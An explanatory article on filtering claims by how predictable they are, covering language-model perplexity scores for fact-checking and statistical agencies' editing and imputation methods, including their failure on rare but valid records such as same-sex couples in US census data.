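# Predictability as a stand-in for truth in automated fact filtering

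## What does it mean to check a claim by predicting it?

Some automated filters check a claim by trying to predict it. The filter hides all or part of the claim, gives a model the surrounding context, and measures how well the model recovers what is hidden. The filter passes claims that the model recovers easily and discards the others or sends them to a person. Statistical agencies have long compared survey answers with predicted values in much the same way. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to statements of fact, using language models, which are trained to predict text.

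An imaginary bakery with six employees answers a monthly business survey. It reports sales of 41,000 euros in April, 42,000 in May and 430,000 in June. To check the June figure, we hide it and have a model estimate it from the headcount, the earlier months and the sales of similar bakeries. The model estimates 43,000 euros. The reported value is ten times as high, which suggests that somebody typed an extra zero.

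One example, about an invented writer, is the sentence "Marta Lind, a novelist from Stockholm, writes her books in Finnish." With the last word hidden, a language model assigns "Swedish" a probability of 0.90, "English" 0.06 and "Finnish" 0.01. Its best guess differs from the claim, so the sentence looks wrong.

Either suspicion could be mistaken. The bakery may have won a June contract with a supermarket chain, and Lind may come from a Finnish-speaking family. Such a record or claim is *rare but valid*, meaning that it is correct even though one would expect something else from similar cases.

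### The reconstruction score

The *second model* is the model that guesses the claim, as distinct from the source that made it. It can be a separate system or, if a language model wrote the claim, another copy of that model. The *reconstruction score* measures how well the second model, given the context but not the claim, reproduces the claim or how high a probability it gives it.

The crudest version records only whether the model's best guess matches the hidden part of the claim. Numbers need a tolerance, so that an estimate of 43,000 counts as a match for a reported 42,600. A finer version takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden part. This log-probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

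| Hidden word | Probability | Match | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.90 | yes | −0.11 |
| English | 0.06 | no | −2.81 |
| Finnish | 0.01 | no | −4.61 |

Logarithms also make longer passages easier to handle. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a hidden phrase has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the phrase's probability is their product, 0.04, and its log-probability is −3.22. Dividing by three gives −1.07 per token, which keeps long phrases from scoring badly merely because they are long. Many papers flip the sign and call the result surprise, or negative log-likelihood. Others report *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprise, which is high when the reconstruction score is low. For this phrase it is 2.9, roughly equivalent to a choice among three equally likely tokens at each step.

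Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020) made early use of perplexity as a test of truth in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on evidence about COVID-19 and then scored claims with it. In their illustration, a model given the words "5G communication transmits" would assign a probability of 0.7 to "information" and 0.0002 to "COVID-19" as the continuation. Among their test claims, the true statement that COVID-19 spreads from person to person had a perplexity of 3.4, compared with 556.2 for the false claim that people catch it from products shipped from overseas.

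When a model scores a whole sentence like this, it sees the earlier words of the claim while it predicts the later ones, so the claim supplies part of its own context. The rest of the context also matters a good deal. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how predictable machine-written stories are and found that a story consisting of the single word "Silence" looked extremely improbable when scored alone, because any text is hard to predict before the reader knows what it is about. Putting the writing prompt in front and counting only the story's tokens fixed the measure. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021) used a fact-checking test with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, where random guessing would get 50 percent. Accuracy fell from 74 to 57 percent when the evidence was removed from the context.

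Some parts of a sentence are also unfair to hide. *FAITH* (2025), a framework for testing how language models handle financial tables, hides a span only if it has one correct answer, agrees with the source document and follows from the context. A test designer who knows the answers can enforce these conditions, but a filter cannot, because it is meant to check whether the claim agrees with its surroundings, and a new fact often does not follow from the context.

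### Counting the mistakes

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to set a threshold, and the filter flags every claim that scores below it. A *false positive* is a correct claim that the filter flags, like the bakery's sales if the contract is real. A *false negative* is an incorrect claim that gets through. A stricter threshold means fewer false negatives and more false positives. For COVID-19 myths, Lee and colleagues considered false negatives more dangerous. An agency that deletes the bakery's contract from its statistics might consider false positives worse.

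The *hit rate* is the share of flagged items that are real errors. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are false before filtering. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) fed language models a stream of true and false claims and held back every claim that was much less probable than the model's own best answer. With one model, their threshold caught 76 percent of lies about facts the model knew, along with 27 percent of true new facts. At those rates, a filter given 500 lies and 500 truths flags 380 lies and 135 truths, a hit rate of 74 percent. Given 50 lies and 950 truths, the same filter flags 38 lies and about 257 truths, and the hit rate drops to 13 percent.

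A filter's accuracy can also look high because most of the claims it checks are false. The 2020 COVID-19 system classified 74.4 percent of 340 political claims correctly, but 263 of those claims were false, so a rule that calls everything false would have been right 77.4 percent of the time. The system did beat that rule on a measure that gives true and false claims equal weight, so it had some ability to tell them apart, but the accuracy figure alone does not show this.

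Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, separates the two ingredients:

log-odds that the claim is true = log [P(claim | true) / P(claim | false)] + log [P(true) / P(false)]

The first term on the right compares how probable this particular claim is among true statements and among false ones. The second is the base rate in another form, which can't be determined from the claim itself. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) built a score on this formula and varied the share of false claims from 10 to 90 percent. When the formula still assumed an even split, the average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequency of true claims grew from about 0.1 to 0.4 in the extreme case. With the right base rate, the gap shrank to as little as 0.04. The ranking of the claims stayed the same throughout, so a score can rank claims usefully and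 still be a poor guide to how likely any one of them is to be true.

### Why anyone uses such a score

Checking a claim by predicting it is attractive mainly because a reconstruction score can be computed from the model and the claim alone. A conventional automatic fact-checker searches for documents and compares the claim with them. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* that this search can add anything from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim. Irrelevant documents can also cause errors.

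Checking a claim by predicting it also needs few or no human verdicts. In early 2020 hardly anyone had labelled claims about COVID-19 as true or false, so a classifier that learns from labels had little to learn from. On the political claims, classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled examples were less accurate than the perplexity system, but with 10,000 they were more accurate. Somebody must still choose the threshold, but Lee and colleagues did that in 2021 with as few as two labelled claims. They reached 67 percent accuracy on a set of scientific claims where always giving the more common verdict yields 59 percent. They also proposed using the score only to decide which claims a human checker reads first.

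Errors often look odd, as when an extra zero makes a small bakery look like a factory. Srey and colleagues tested plain log-likelihood on true and false statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In English, a randomly chosen true statement scored better than a randomly chosen false one about 72 percent of the time. The average across all eight languages was 64 percent, and chance would be 50. The scores do help distinguish true from false, but only modestly for such short, simple statements. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets and found that scores based on output probabilities often did worse than methods that read a model's internal activity. However, many of these internal methods need labelled claims for training, which makes them less convenient.

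### What a high score can mean

A claim may score well because it is true, because it is typical, or because the model is reproducing it from its training text. *Typicality* is how closely a claim or record matches what is usual for cases that share its context.

Suppose Lind does write in Finnish. That claim is true but atypical, and it scores −4.61, while the false claim that she writes in Swedish scores −0.11. Suppose we then add an encyclopedia article about her to the model's training text, and the probability of "Finnish" rises to 0.95. The score for the true claim rises to −0.05 because the training text now includes the answer, although Lind has not changed her language and Stockholm novelists are no more likely than before to write in Finnish.

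The 5G example cannot separate these explanations, because "information" is both a true ending and a very ordinary one. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated them by comparing an unlikely but possible event, a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer, with an impossible one, a car getting a parking ticket from a brake. "Brake" is more closely related to "car" than "explorer" is. On pairs like this, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time, and in a family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones did no better. The study covers only one sort of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living being can do. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the view that the probability of a sentence mainly tracks whether it could be true.

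Good science can look improbable too. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored more than two million papers and found that those on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity on average. All the papers appeared after the models' training ended, so memorization can't explain the result. High-perplexity papers were also unusually common among the most discounted work, so a paper with high perplexity could be very good or very bad.

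Prior exposure is harder to strip out of ordinary claims. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that models' internal signals of truth weaken when the same statement appears in a superficially different form, and concludes that those signals lean on resemblance to the training data. The experiment by Metales and Grabenheinrich varied truth and prior knowledge separately, with these results across three models:

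| Kind of claim | True? | Contradicts what the model knows? | Share held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | yes | no | 17–20% |
| New fact about an invented person | yes | no | 27–33% |
| Lie about an invented person | no | no | 29–34% |
| Update to a known fact | yes | yes | 67–84% |
| Lie about a known fact | no | yes | 71–81% |

The last column tracks contradiction much more closely than truth. The bottom two rows are similar partly because the researchers drew updates and lies from the same kind of altered facts and declared some of them true within the experiment. But when the world really changes, a true report of the change also contradicts what a model has learned, until the model learns of the change. A more serious problem for the score is that the model's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't depend on the claim, separated lies about known facts from new truths about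 as well as the score did.

A falsehood can be easy to predict. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report in *TruthfulQA* that the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered a trick question by saying that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They call such answers imitative falsehoods because the text the model learned from makes them likely. Imitative falsehoods are one kind of *coherent error*, a falsehood that follows a consistent pattern, so a model can predict it.

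The central question about these filters is whether the reconstruction score measures correctness or the typicality that usually accompanies it. Most claims in everyday material are both correct and typical, so a filter can do well there by responding to either. Rare but valid claims and coherent errors are better tests, because a filter that responds to typicality wrongly flags the rare claims and lets the errors through.

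## How do statistical agencies use predicted values to find errors?

Survey answers can be wrong because respondents misread a question or deliberately give a false answer, or because clerks mistype a figure. Agencies look for these errors with an *edit*, a check that marks a reported value as impossible or suspicious. They then use *imputation* to fill in missing or rejected values with estimates made from other data. In *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025) estimate that this work takes up to 20 percent of the resources used to produce a statistic. Agencies began to compare reports with predictions partly to check fewer records by hand.

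### Fixed rules and the smallest change

Early edits were mostly fixed rules. Fellegi and Holt turned them into a system in a 1976 paper, reprinted in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994). Subject experts list the combinations of answers that cannot go together, such as being under 15 and being married, and a computer checks every record against the list. When a record fails, the computer finds the fewest answers it could change to make the record satisfy every edit, and imputes new values for only those answers. Fellegi and Holt wanted to keep as much of the original data as possible, and argued that if errors are fairly rare, the smallest change will probably fall on the answers that are wrong.

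The smallest change that would repair a record isn't always clear from the written rules, called edits. In one example, a person under 15 is listed as married and as the spouse of the head of the household. One edit forbids anyone under 15 to have ever been married, and another forbids anyone who is not currently married to be the head's spouse. The record breaks only the first edit, but no other marital status would satisfy both. Together the two edits imply an unwritten third, that a person under 15 cannot be the head's spouse. The record breaks this edit too. Age is the only answer involved in both broken edits, so changing it to 15 or over repairs the record. But a correct record of a 14-year-old girl married to the head of a household would fail the same edits, and the computer would wrongly raise her age.

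Fellegi and Holt wanted replacement values to preserve the mix of answers among the records that pass the edits. If somebody's employment status is wrong, the computer can copy the status of a randomly chosen person of the same age, sex and occupation. Inserting the average every time would make the population look more uniform than it is. Even so, the copied value tends to be typical of its group because it comes from people whose records passed the edits. Fellegi and Holt recommended going back to the respondent whenever time and money allow, because they did not want agencies "manufacturing" data.

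Agencies now also impute reports that have not arrived yet. In *Methodological aspects from use cases in Machine Learning techniques for early imputation*, Barragán Andrés describes projects in Italy, Germany, Spain and Poland that predict the missing records so agencies can publish sooner. In these early estimates, predictions stand in for a significant part of the latest data.

In another chapter of the United Nations volume, Garcia Rubio and Peirats Cuesta, of Spain's statistics office, tested automatic correction by planting random errors in records and letting the computer repair them. They planted 6,504 errors in an answer that determined which later questions a person had to answer, and the computer made 6,495 changes to it. When they planted 6,620 errors in an answer tied to only one or two others, the computer made only 1,832 changes. They explain that when so few other answers bear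 on the wrong one, the smallest change may alter a correct answer instead. So even with fixed rules, the computer locates an error best when the rest of the record strongly indicates what the answer should be.

### From rules to anticipated values

Sales can take almost any value, so a list of impossible combinations can't settle whether the imaginary bakery from the previous section really sold 430,000 euros' worth of bread in June. An agency also needs some idea of what sales to expect.

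In 1986 Hidiroglou and Berthelot proposed a method for surveys that repeat every month or quarter. It divides each business's current figure by its previous one and compares this ratio with the median ratio across all businesses. A business whose ratio is ten times the median scores 9, and one whose ratio is a tenth of the median scores −9, so rises and falls count equally. The method then multiplies the score by the larger of the two figures raised to a power U, which the agency sets between 0 and 1. Size makes no difference when U is 0, but when U is 0.4, a jump at one business counts about six times as much as the same relative jump at a business one hundredth its size. The method flags any result that is more than C times as far from the median result as the quartile on the same side is. The agency also chooses C.

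The method's implicit prediction is the previous figure multiplied by the median ratio. Höglund Davila of Statistics Sweden, writing in the United Nations volume, tested the method on 1,549 reports of domestic deliveries, 38 of which the agency's editors had changed. With U at 0.4 and C at 41, it flagged 28 reports. The editors had changed only nine of these, but those nine accounted for 99.7 percent of the total amount changed.

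The method nearly missed the error that needed the largest correction. One firm reported 7,403,131 for January, and the editors cut this to 7,403, presumably because the firm had answered in kronor instead of thousands of kronor. Its December figure, 14,648,285, looks like the same mistake, so the January report showed a fall by half instead of a thousandfold jump. With U at 0.4, the method caught the error because the firm appeared to be enormous. With U at 0.3 or lower and C unchanged, it missed the error, and the seven corrected reports it did find covered only 43 percent of the amount changed. When a respondent makes the same mistake every month, a prediction based on last month's report contains it too, so the new report looks consistent.

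Some agencies also look for reports that are too easy to predict. In the same volume, Ferguson, of the US Department of Agriculture, describes a check on the total weight of slaughtered hogs, which should vary from week to week. If it barely changes, somebody may have copied it from an earlier questionnaire. Statisticians call such values *inliers* because they lie well inside the limits of ordinary edits.

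Latouche and Berthelot developed the use of an explicit prediction in 1992. *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* (Forteza and García-Uribe, 2025) describes how the agency first estimates an *anticipated value* for each respondent and question, for instance from the mean or median of similar units in an earlier period. The agency then turns the gap between the reported and anticipated values into a score and checks the respondents with the highest scores more closely. This method, called *selective editing*, suited agencies that wanted to spend less and, as Berthelot and Latouche (1993) note in *Improving the Efficiency of Data Collection*, to bother their respondents less.

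The prediction can come from any model. Nordbotten (1995), in *Editing statistical records by neural networks*, treated editing as a task for neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a formula written by a statistician. *Neural network imputation applied to the Norwegian 1990 population census data* (1996) used such networks to predict people's survey answers from administrative records. Bråten (1997), in *Data editing with Artificial Neural Networks*, tried them on missing answers in the rent survey used for Norway's consumer price index. A more recent design, described in *Time series editing using ML* on Statistics Denmark's website, is especially close to a reconstruction score. It is a network with an encoder and a decoder, the usual arrangement for compressing data and rebuilding them. Such a network normally receives the suspicious value as part of its input,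 but the second model in a claim filter has to work without the claim.

### How the British score works

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, publishes its score in a software guide, *Selective Editing in Python*:

score = 100 × weight × |reported value − predicted value| / standardising factor

The weight is the number of population units the respondent represents. The predicted value is normally the respondent's own cleaned figure from the previous period. If no clean response exists, the agency uses an imputed or constructed figure for that period or, if that is missing too, a second predictor called the auxiliary value. The standardising factor is the previous period's weighted estimate for the respondent's group. A person reviews respondents whose scores reach their group's threshold, and the rest pass unchecked.

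In the guide's first example, a respondent with a weight of 20 reports 800. The previous period has no figure, so the guide uses the auxiliary value, 424, as the prediction. The gap is 376 and the standardising factor is 800,000, which gives 100 × 20 × 376 / 800,000 = 0.94. Replacing the report with the prediction would move the group's estimate by 0.94 percent of its previous level. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the record goes to review.

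The decision depends on the choice of predictor as well as on the report. Eight of the ten made-up records in the guide have both a previous figure and an auxiliary value. The ONS rule uses the previous figure for them, but the same formula also works with the other:

| Reported | Previous figure | Auxiliary value | Score from previous figure | Score from auxiliary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 985 | 345 | 312 | 1.60 (review) | 1.68 (review) |
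| 997 | 773 | 912 | 0.56 (pass) | 0.21 (pass) |
| 736 | 377 | 646 | 0.90 (review) | 0.23 (pass) |
| 621 | 673 | 898 | 0.13 (pass) | 0.69 (review) |

Switching predictors reverses the decision for two of the eight records (the last two rows), even though the report stays the same. The guide therefore calls for both predictors to be good.

The ONS score measures how much an error would matter if the whole gap were an error. Reconstruction scores include no equivalent of its weight or standardising factor. If a language model assigns the same probability to a wrong house number and a wrong drug dose, both get the same score, although the wrong dose could kill somebody. However, the ONS formula doesn't include the probability that the report is wrong. A gap of 376 counts the same for a business whose figures hardly ever change as for one whose figures vary widely.

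### Separating bad reports from bad predictions

A large gap can come from a bad report or from a bad prediction. Di Zio and Guarnera, in *A Contamination Model for Selective Editing* (2013), make this the starting point of their method:

reported − predicted = (reported − true) + (true − predicted)

The first bracket is measurement error and the second is prediction error. The bakery's June report exceeds its prediction of 43,000 euros by 387,000. That whole difference is measurement error if somebody typed an extra zero, and prediction error if the supermarket contract is real. Di Zio and Guarnera point out that traditional scores cannot estimate the two parts separately when only raw data are available. An agency that sets a threshold on such a score therefore doesn't know how much error it is leaving in the published figure.

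Di Zio and Guarnera model how errors arise. They assume that true values follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around a prediction. Most records report the true value exactly, but a fraction *p* contain an added error drawn from a second bell curve centred on zero. Erroneous reports therefore centre on the same prediction as correct ones, but their variance is *a* times as large. For business figures, where a mistake tends to multiply a value, Di Zio and Guarnera apply the model to logarithms.

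Let z be the gap between report and prediction, measured in standard deviations of the correct records. Apart from a constant that cancels out, the two kinds of record produce a gap of that size with these frequencies:

correct: (1 − p) × exp(−z²/2)

erroneous: p × (1/√a) × exp(−z²/(2a))

Dividing the second by the first gives the odds that the report is wrong:

odds of error = [p/(1 − p)] × (1/√a) × exp[(z²/2) × (1 − 1/a)]

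Suppose that 5 percent of records contain errors and that their variance is ten times that of the correct ones. The first two factors then multiply to 0.0166. At three standard deviations the exponential is 57.4, so the odds are about 0.96 to 1 and the probability of error is 0.49. The middle column below gives the results for a 5 percent error rate, and the columns beside it change only the base rate:

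| Gap in standard deviations | 1% of records wrong | 5% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

This is Bayes' rule, as in the formula for the truth of a claim, with the base rate in p/(1 − p) and the evidence in the other two factors. The agency doesn't need labelled errors to use it, because an algorithm can estimate p, a, the predictions and the spread of the correct records from the survey data by looking for the values that make the observed reports most probable.

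The method then estimates how large each error is likely to be. If a report is wrong and a is 10, the best estimate of the true value lies a tenth of the way from the prediction to the report, so nine tenths of the gap is probably error. Multiplying this by the probability of error gives the expected error. For a report two standard deviations from its prediction, the expected error is 0.09 × 1.8, or about 0.16 standard deviations. For a report four standard deviations away, it is 0.96 × 3.6, or about 3.4. Doubling the gap here makes the expected error about 21 times as large. Di Zio and Guarnera multiply the expected error by the record's weight and divide by the estimated total to get the score. The agency reviews records from the highest score downwards until the expected error left in the total falls below its chosen limit.

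Di Zio and Guarnera of Istat, the Italian statistics office, tested the method on labour costs from 5,399 Italian firms. They treated the existing data as correct, drew samples of 1,000 firms and planted errors in up to 7 percent of the records. They multiplied some values by 1,000, swapped two digits in others and replaced others with 1. With a limit of 1 percent on the remaining error, the method selected 2.4 percent of the records on average. Someone who knew all the true values would have needed to select 1.7 percent. A version of the score without the probability of error selected 61 percent, because it treated nearly every ordinary prediction error as a mistake in the report.

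The reviews reduced the typical error in the total from more than ten times the true value to 0.6 percent of it. Most of the planted errors stayed in the data, but they were too small to matter for the total. The planted errors did not follow the bell curve that the model assumes, so the result doesn't depend on that assumption holding exactly. However, values a thousand times too large caused most of the error in the total, and these are easy to catch. Istat has used the method for surveys of building permits, earnings and information technology, and *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* reports its use on the quarterly turnover of Lithuanian service firms.

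### When correct records look like errors

The contamination model separates measurement error from prediction error by assuming that all correct records have the same spread around their predictions, so any extra spread must come from mistakes. But real populations can include businesses whose correct figures are harder to predict, such as bakeries that occasionally win a large contract.

Suppose a share q of the records belongs to such a group, and its correct values are spread around the prediction exactly as widely as the erroneous ones. If N(σ²) stands for the bell curve of ordinary correct records and N(aσ²) for the wider one, the distribution of all reports is:

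(1 − p − q) × N(σ²) + (p + q) × N(aσ²)

The shares p and q appear only as a sum, so a survey with 5 percent errors and no unusual businesses produces the same distribution of reports as one with 5 percent unusual businesses and no errors. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, because both explanations would still fit equally well. Di Zio and Guarnera's model has no q, so its estimate of the error rate includes both groups. If 2 percent of the records are wrong and 3 percent are unusual but correct, the model gives a record four standard deviations from its prediction an error probability of 0.96. The correct probability is two fifths of that, or 0.38. Di Zio and Guarnera did not test this case, but the result follows from their formula.

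The model gives the bakery's tenfold jump in sales the same probability of error whether a clerk added a zero or a supermarket placed an order. Suppose the natural logarithms of ordinary bakeries' sales deviate from their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.5. A tenfold jump is then 4.6 standard deviations. If 5 percent of reports contain errors, and those reports have ten times the variance of correct ones, the model puts the probability of error above 0.99.

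The agency cannot tell from the size of the gap alone whether a record is wrong or just unusual, but more information can help. If the agency knows which bakeries supply supermarkets, it can predict their values separately. Some errors also have a recognisable form. The Swedish firm's report would have made sense after division by exactly 1,000, and a real contract would rarely change a figure by such a round factor. The agency can also telephone the bakery to check.

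### What a model learns from past editing

Recent systems use machine learning to draw on much more information than the gap between reported and predicted values, and they learn from the decisions of earlier editors. Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, surveys households about their property, debts and income every few years. Reviewers read the completed interviews, and if they find a serious problem they cannot solve from the available information, the bank has the household telephoned again. Forteza and García-Uribe, who work at the bank, trained several models to predict these follow-up calls using the 2017 and 2020 surveys, in which reviewers had requested calls for about a sixth of the interviews.

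They decided against anticipated values because a household's finances and even its members change between surveys, so its last answer doesn't reliably predict its next one. Their models instead use about 275 other variables, including household characteristics, the time spent on each part of the interview, automatic error checks and words from the interviewer's comments. The best model combines many small decision trees. When it compared a household that reviewers had chosen to recontact with one they had not, it scored the first higher about 76 percent of the time, and 73 percent of the time on the 2022 survey, which was not used in training. Without an anticipated value, the score can't be split into the probability of an error and its likely effect on the published figures.

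A high score means that an interview resembles those that led reviewers to request another call. The most important variable was the number of days since the start of the survey, and early interviews had higher scores. Forteza and García-Uribe attribute this to interviewers making more mistakes at the beginning. The bank also reviews many additional interviews in that period to give feedback to interviewers who need close supervision, so part of the pattern may reflect these extra reviews. Households with more complicated finances also tended to score higher. They have more to misreport, but a model trained on recontacts would give them higher scores even if reviewers were merely more suspicious of them.

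Forteza and García-Uribe found that the interviewer's identity and the region explained about 5 percent of the variation in the model's prediction errors. Adding the reviewer's identity raised the share to 20 percent. Two reviewers could apparently treat similar interviews differently, which no model could predict from the interviews alone. The model did slightly worse when the researchers counted only the recontacts in which the household answered.

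Spain's statistics office, INE, uses a target closer to the truth. Barragán and colleagues define the score as the record's weight multiplied by the expected difference between the raw value and the true value. For a category, such as social class in the Spanish part of the European Health Interview Survey, the expected difference becomes the probability that the recorded category is wrong. They estimate this probability with a random forest, another method that combines many decision trees, trained on past records for which the office kept both the raw and the checked answer. In the pilot, the half of the records with the highest priority contained about three quarters of the errors.

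The office uses two models for business turnover. The first estimates the probability that a figure is wrong. The second, trained only on wrong figures, estimates the size of the error. Multiplying the two estimates gives an expected error like Di Zio and Guarnera's, but without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The models can learn to tell correct but unusual reports from erroneous ones if the two groups differ in some other recorded variable and past editors told them apart.

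That condition matters because neither Spanish project has the true values during training. Barragán and colleagues write their formula with the true value, then substitute the checked value. Suppose that 10 percent of the reports are wrong in each of two groups, and that editors notice 80 percent of the errors in the first group and 20 percent in the second. The corrections then give error rates of 8 and 2 percent, and a model that learns them perfectly will estimate that reports in the first group are four times as likely to be wrong. If editors also "correct" some accurate reports because they look strange, the model learns to count those as errors. Accuracy on held-out records will not reveal either problem, since the same editors produced the answers. Older methods have a similar weakness. According to Di Zio and Guarnera, agencies usually set their thresholds with edited data from an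 earlier survey and assume that the edited values are true.

Planting errors avoids some of this dependence. *A Neural Network Architecture for Data Editing* took the final version of the Bank of Italy's 2003 business survey, altered some records to imitate known kinds of error, and trained networks to recognise which records had changed. On separate test data, the networks were right about 92 percent of the time for employment, 80 percent for sales and 70 percent for investment. The researchers knew which records they had altered, so they didn't have to rely on an editor's suspicions to label errors. But the networks could learn only the kinds of error the researchers had imitated, and any mistake left in the final survey file counted as correct.

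INE's health survey system keeps learning while the survey is running, because each record that a clerk checks joins the training data before the next batch arrives. Clerks checked all of the first 5,000 records, so the model began with a fair sample of both good and bad answers. If clerks then check only the records that the model ranks highest, the new training data will contain little information about the records it ranks lowest. Clerks may then never see, or correct, errors that the model has wrongly learned to rank low.

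## What happens to survey records that are rare but valid?

Most survey answers that an edit flags turn out to be correct, or at least nobody finds an error in them. According to Statistics Canada's *Quality Guidelines*, the hit rate of such edits is "often as low as 20-30%". In the Swedish test described earlier, it was 32 percent.

A false alarm does little harm if a clerk calls the bakery, hears about the supermarket contract and leaves the figure alone, but it does more if the clerk or a program replaces the figure with a more ordinary one. Statistics Canada warns its staff that people often mistake changes for corrections, that after a certain point editing introduces as many errors as it removes, and that fitting data to the "implicit models" in the edits can cause bias. Suppose an edit flags every bakery whose sales more than triple in a month, and clerks reduce those figures. The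 edited data will then show no such increases, and if the agency uses them to set next year's limits, the old limits will look right.

Statisticians use *over-editing* to mean continuing checks that no longer noticeably change the published estimates. The Canadian guidelines cite a 1997 chapter by Granquist and Kovar in favour of selective editing. In *The New View on Editing* (1997), Granquist concluded from numerous evaluations that improvements in quality could not justify the heavy cost of editing. Granquist rejected the older belief that more and tighter checks always give better data, and wanted agencies to use edits mainly to learn where errors come from.

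A low hit rate is evidence of wasted effort more than of damage. It doesn't show how many correct answers an agency overwrote, because counting those requires the true values. The hit rate may even be too high, if the agency also counts clerks' changes to accurate figures as hits.

### How imputation shrinks the gap between groups

Imputation can distort the figures for an unusual group even when no edit has rejected anything. Suppose an agency fills in missing wages with those of similar people, called *donors*, matched on age, sex and occupation but not on union membership. Some union members will then be assigned non-members' wages. Hirsch and Schumacher called this distortion *match bias* in a 2004 paper on the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households.

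Say that union members earn 30 dollars an hour, other workers with the same characteristics earn 20, and one worker in ten belongs to a union. The average donor earns 21 dollars. If 30 percent of each group have imputed wages, the published averages are:

union members: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 21 = 27.30

other workers: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 21 = 20.30

The gap shrinks from 10 dollars to 7, a drop of 30 percent, which is the share of wages that the agency imputed. The measured average wage falls by 2.70 dollars for union members and rises by 0.30 for the others, because most donors come from the larger group. The smaller a group is, the closer its imputed values are to the average for everyone else.

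Hirsch and Schumacher reported that about 30 percent of workers in the survey had imputed earnings, and that estimates of the union wage advantage for the most recent years were about five percentage points too low. Matching on union membership would remove this bias, but the pay gap would still be underestimated for any other group that differs in pay and isn't included in the matching.

### Two ways to edit a same-sex marriage

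Edits to US census records have affected same-sex couples more visibly than most groups. The census form asks for each person's sex and relationship to the *householder*, somebody who owns or rents the home. Until 2020 it didn't ask directly whether a couple was same-sex, so the Census Bureau inferred this from those two answers.

In 1990 the Census Bureau accepted two people of the same sex as unmarried partners but treated two spouses of the same sex as a contradiction. If the spouses also gave their marital status as married, the Bureau usually changed the sex of the one listed as husband or wife and counted them as a different-sex married couple (Black, Gates and colleagues, 2007, *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census*).

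When same-sex couples reported being spouses in the 2000 census, the Bureau kept the reported sex and changed the relationship to unmarried partner. O'Connell and Lofquist (2009), in *Counting Same-sex Couples*, give several reasons. People generally report their sex more reliably than anything else on the form, so it seemed better not to change that answer. The 1996 Defense of Marriage Act required federal agencies to recognise only marriages between a man and a woman. The Bureau also wanted to preserve what the couples had apparently meant. Of the 594,391 same-sex couples in the official count for 2000, 253,377 had reported being spouses.

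A trial run of the census in 1998 had already given some idea of what this change would merge. Fields and Clark (1999), in *Unbinding the Ties*, examined the unedited answers from Sacramento, California, and from an area around Columbia, South Carolina:

| | Sacramento | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex couples reporting marriage | 360 | 849 |
| Same-sex couples reporting as unmarried partners | 819 | 326 |
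| Share of the merged group that had reported marriage | 31% | 72% |
| Opposite-sex married couples | 49,582 | 108,722 |

The couples reporting marriage were older and much more likely to have children at home. In Sacramento, the share with children at home was 50 to 60 percent, compared with 8 to 20 percent among the unmarried partners. Fields and Clark concluded that merging the two groups would misrepresent both. They suspected that couples raising children considered themselves married in a social sense, since no state yet allowed them to marry legally.

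Users of the public data could not undo the merger. The Bureau treated the change as a consistency edit, so the files marked the new relationship as "not allocated", the same label used for unchanged answers. O'Connell and Gooding explain in *Editing Unmarried Couples in Census Bureau Data* that outside researchers tried to identify the changed records from other edits to marital status, but that this evidence was at best suggestive.

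These were fixed rules, not statistical predictions. Nobody estimated how probable a same-sex marriage was or set a threshold, so we can't use the case to estimate how often a reconstruction score would make the same mistake. It does show that automatic replacement, once triggered, can remove a whole category from the results, since the published number of same-sex spouses was zero whatever couples wrote on their forms. Under Bayes' rule, a base rate of zero stays at zero regardless of the evidence, and the edit had the same effect.

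That became a practical problem in May 2004, when same-sex couples began to marry in Massachusetts. By the end of 2007, 11,145 couples had done so. In the Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, the share of same-sex couples in Massachusetts who reported being spouses rose from 44 percent in 2004 to 57 percent in 2005. O'Connell and Lofquist thought the rise might reflect the new marriages, though the samples were small. Until the 2013 survey, the Bureau still changed every one of these spouses to an unmarried partner before publication.

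### Most of the reported marriages were mistakes

So far this looks like a simple story of an agency erasing correct answers. But most of the answers it changed were probably wrong.

A hypothetical region has 1,000,000 opposite-sex married couples and 3,000 same-sex ones. In 5 of every 1,000 opposite-sex couples, somebody ticks the wrong sex for one spouse. This adds 5,000 false same-sex marriages to the 3,000 real ones, so about 62 percent of the reported same-sex marriages are false, even though 99.5 percent of opposite-sex couples filled in the form correctly.

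The 2010 census came out almost exactly like this. O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, estimated that 62 percent of the households reporting same-sex spouses were really opposite-sex couples. For unmarried partners the figure was only 7 percent:

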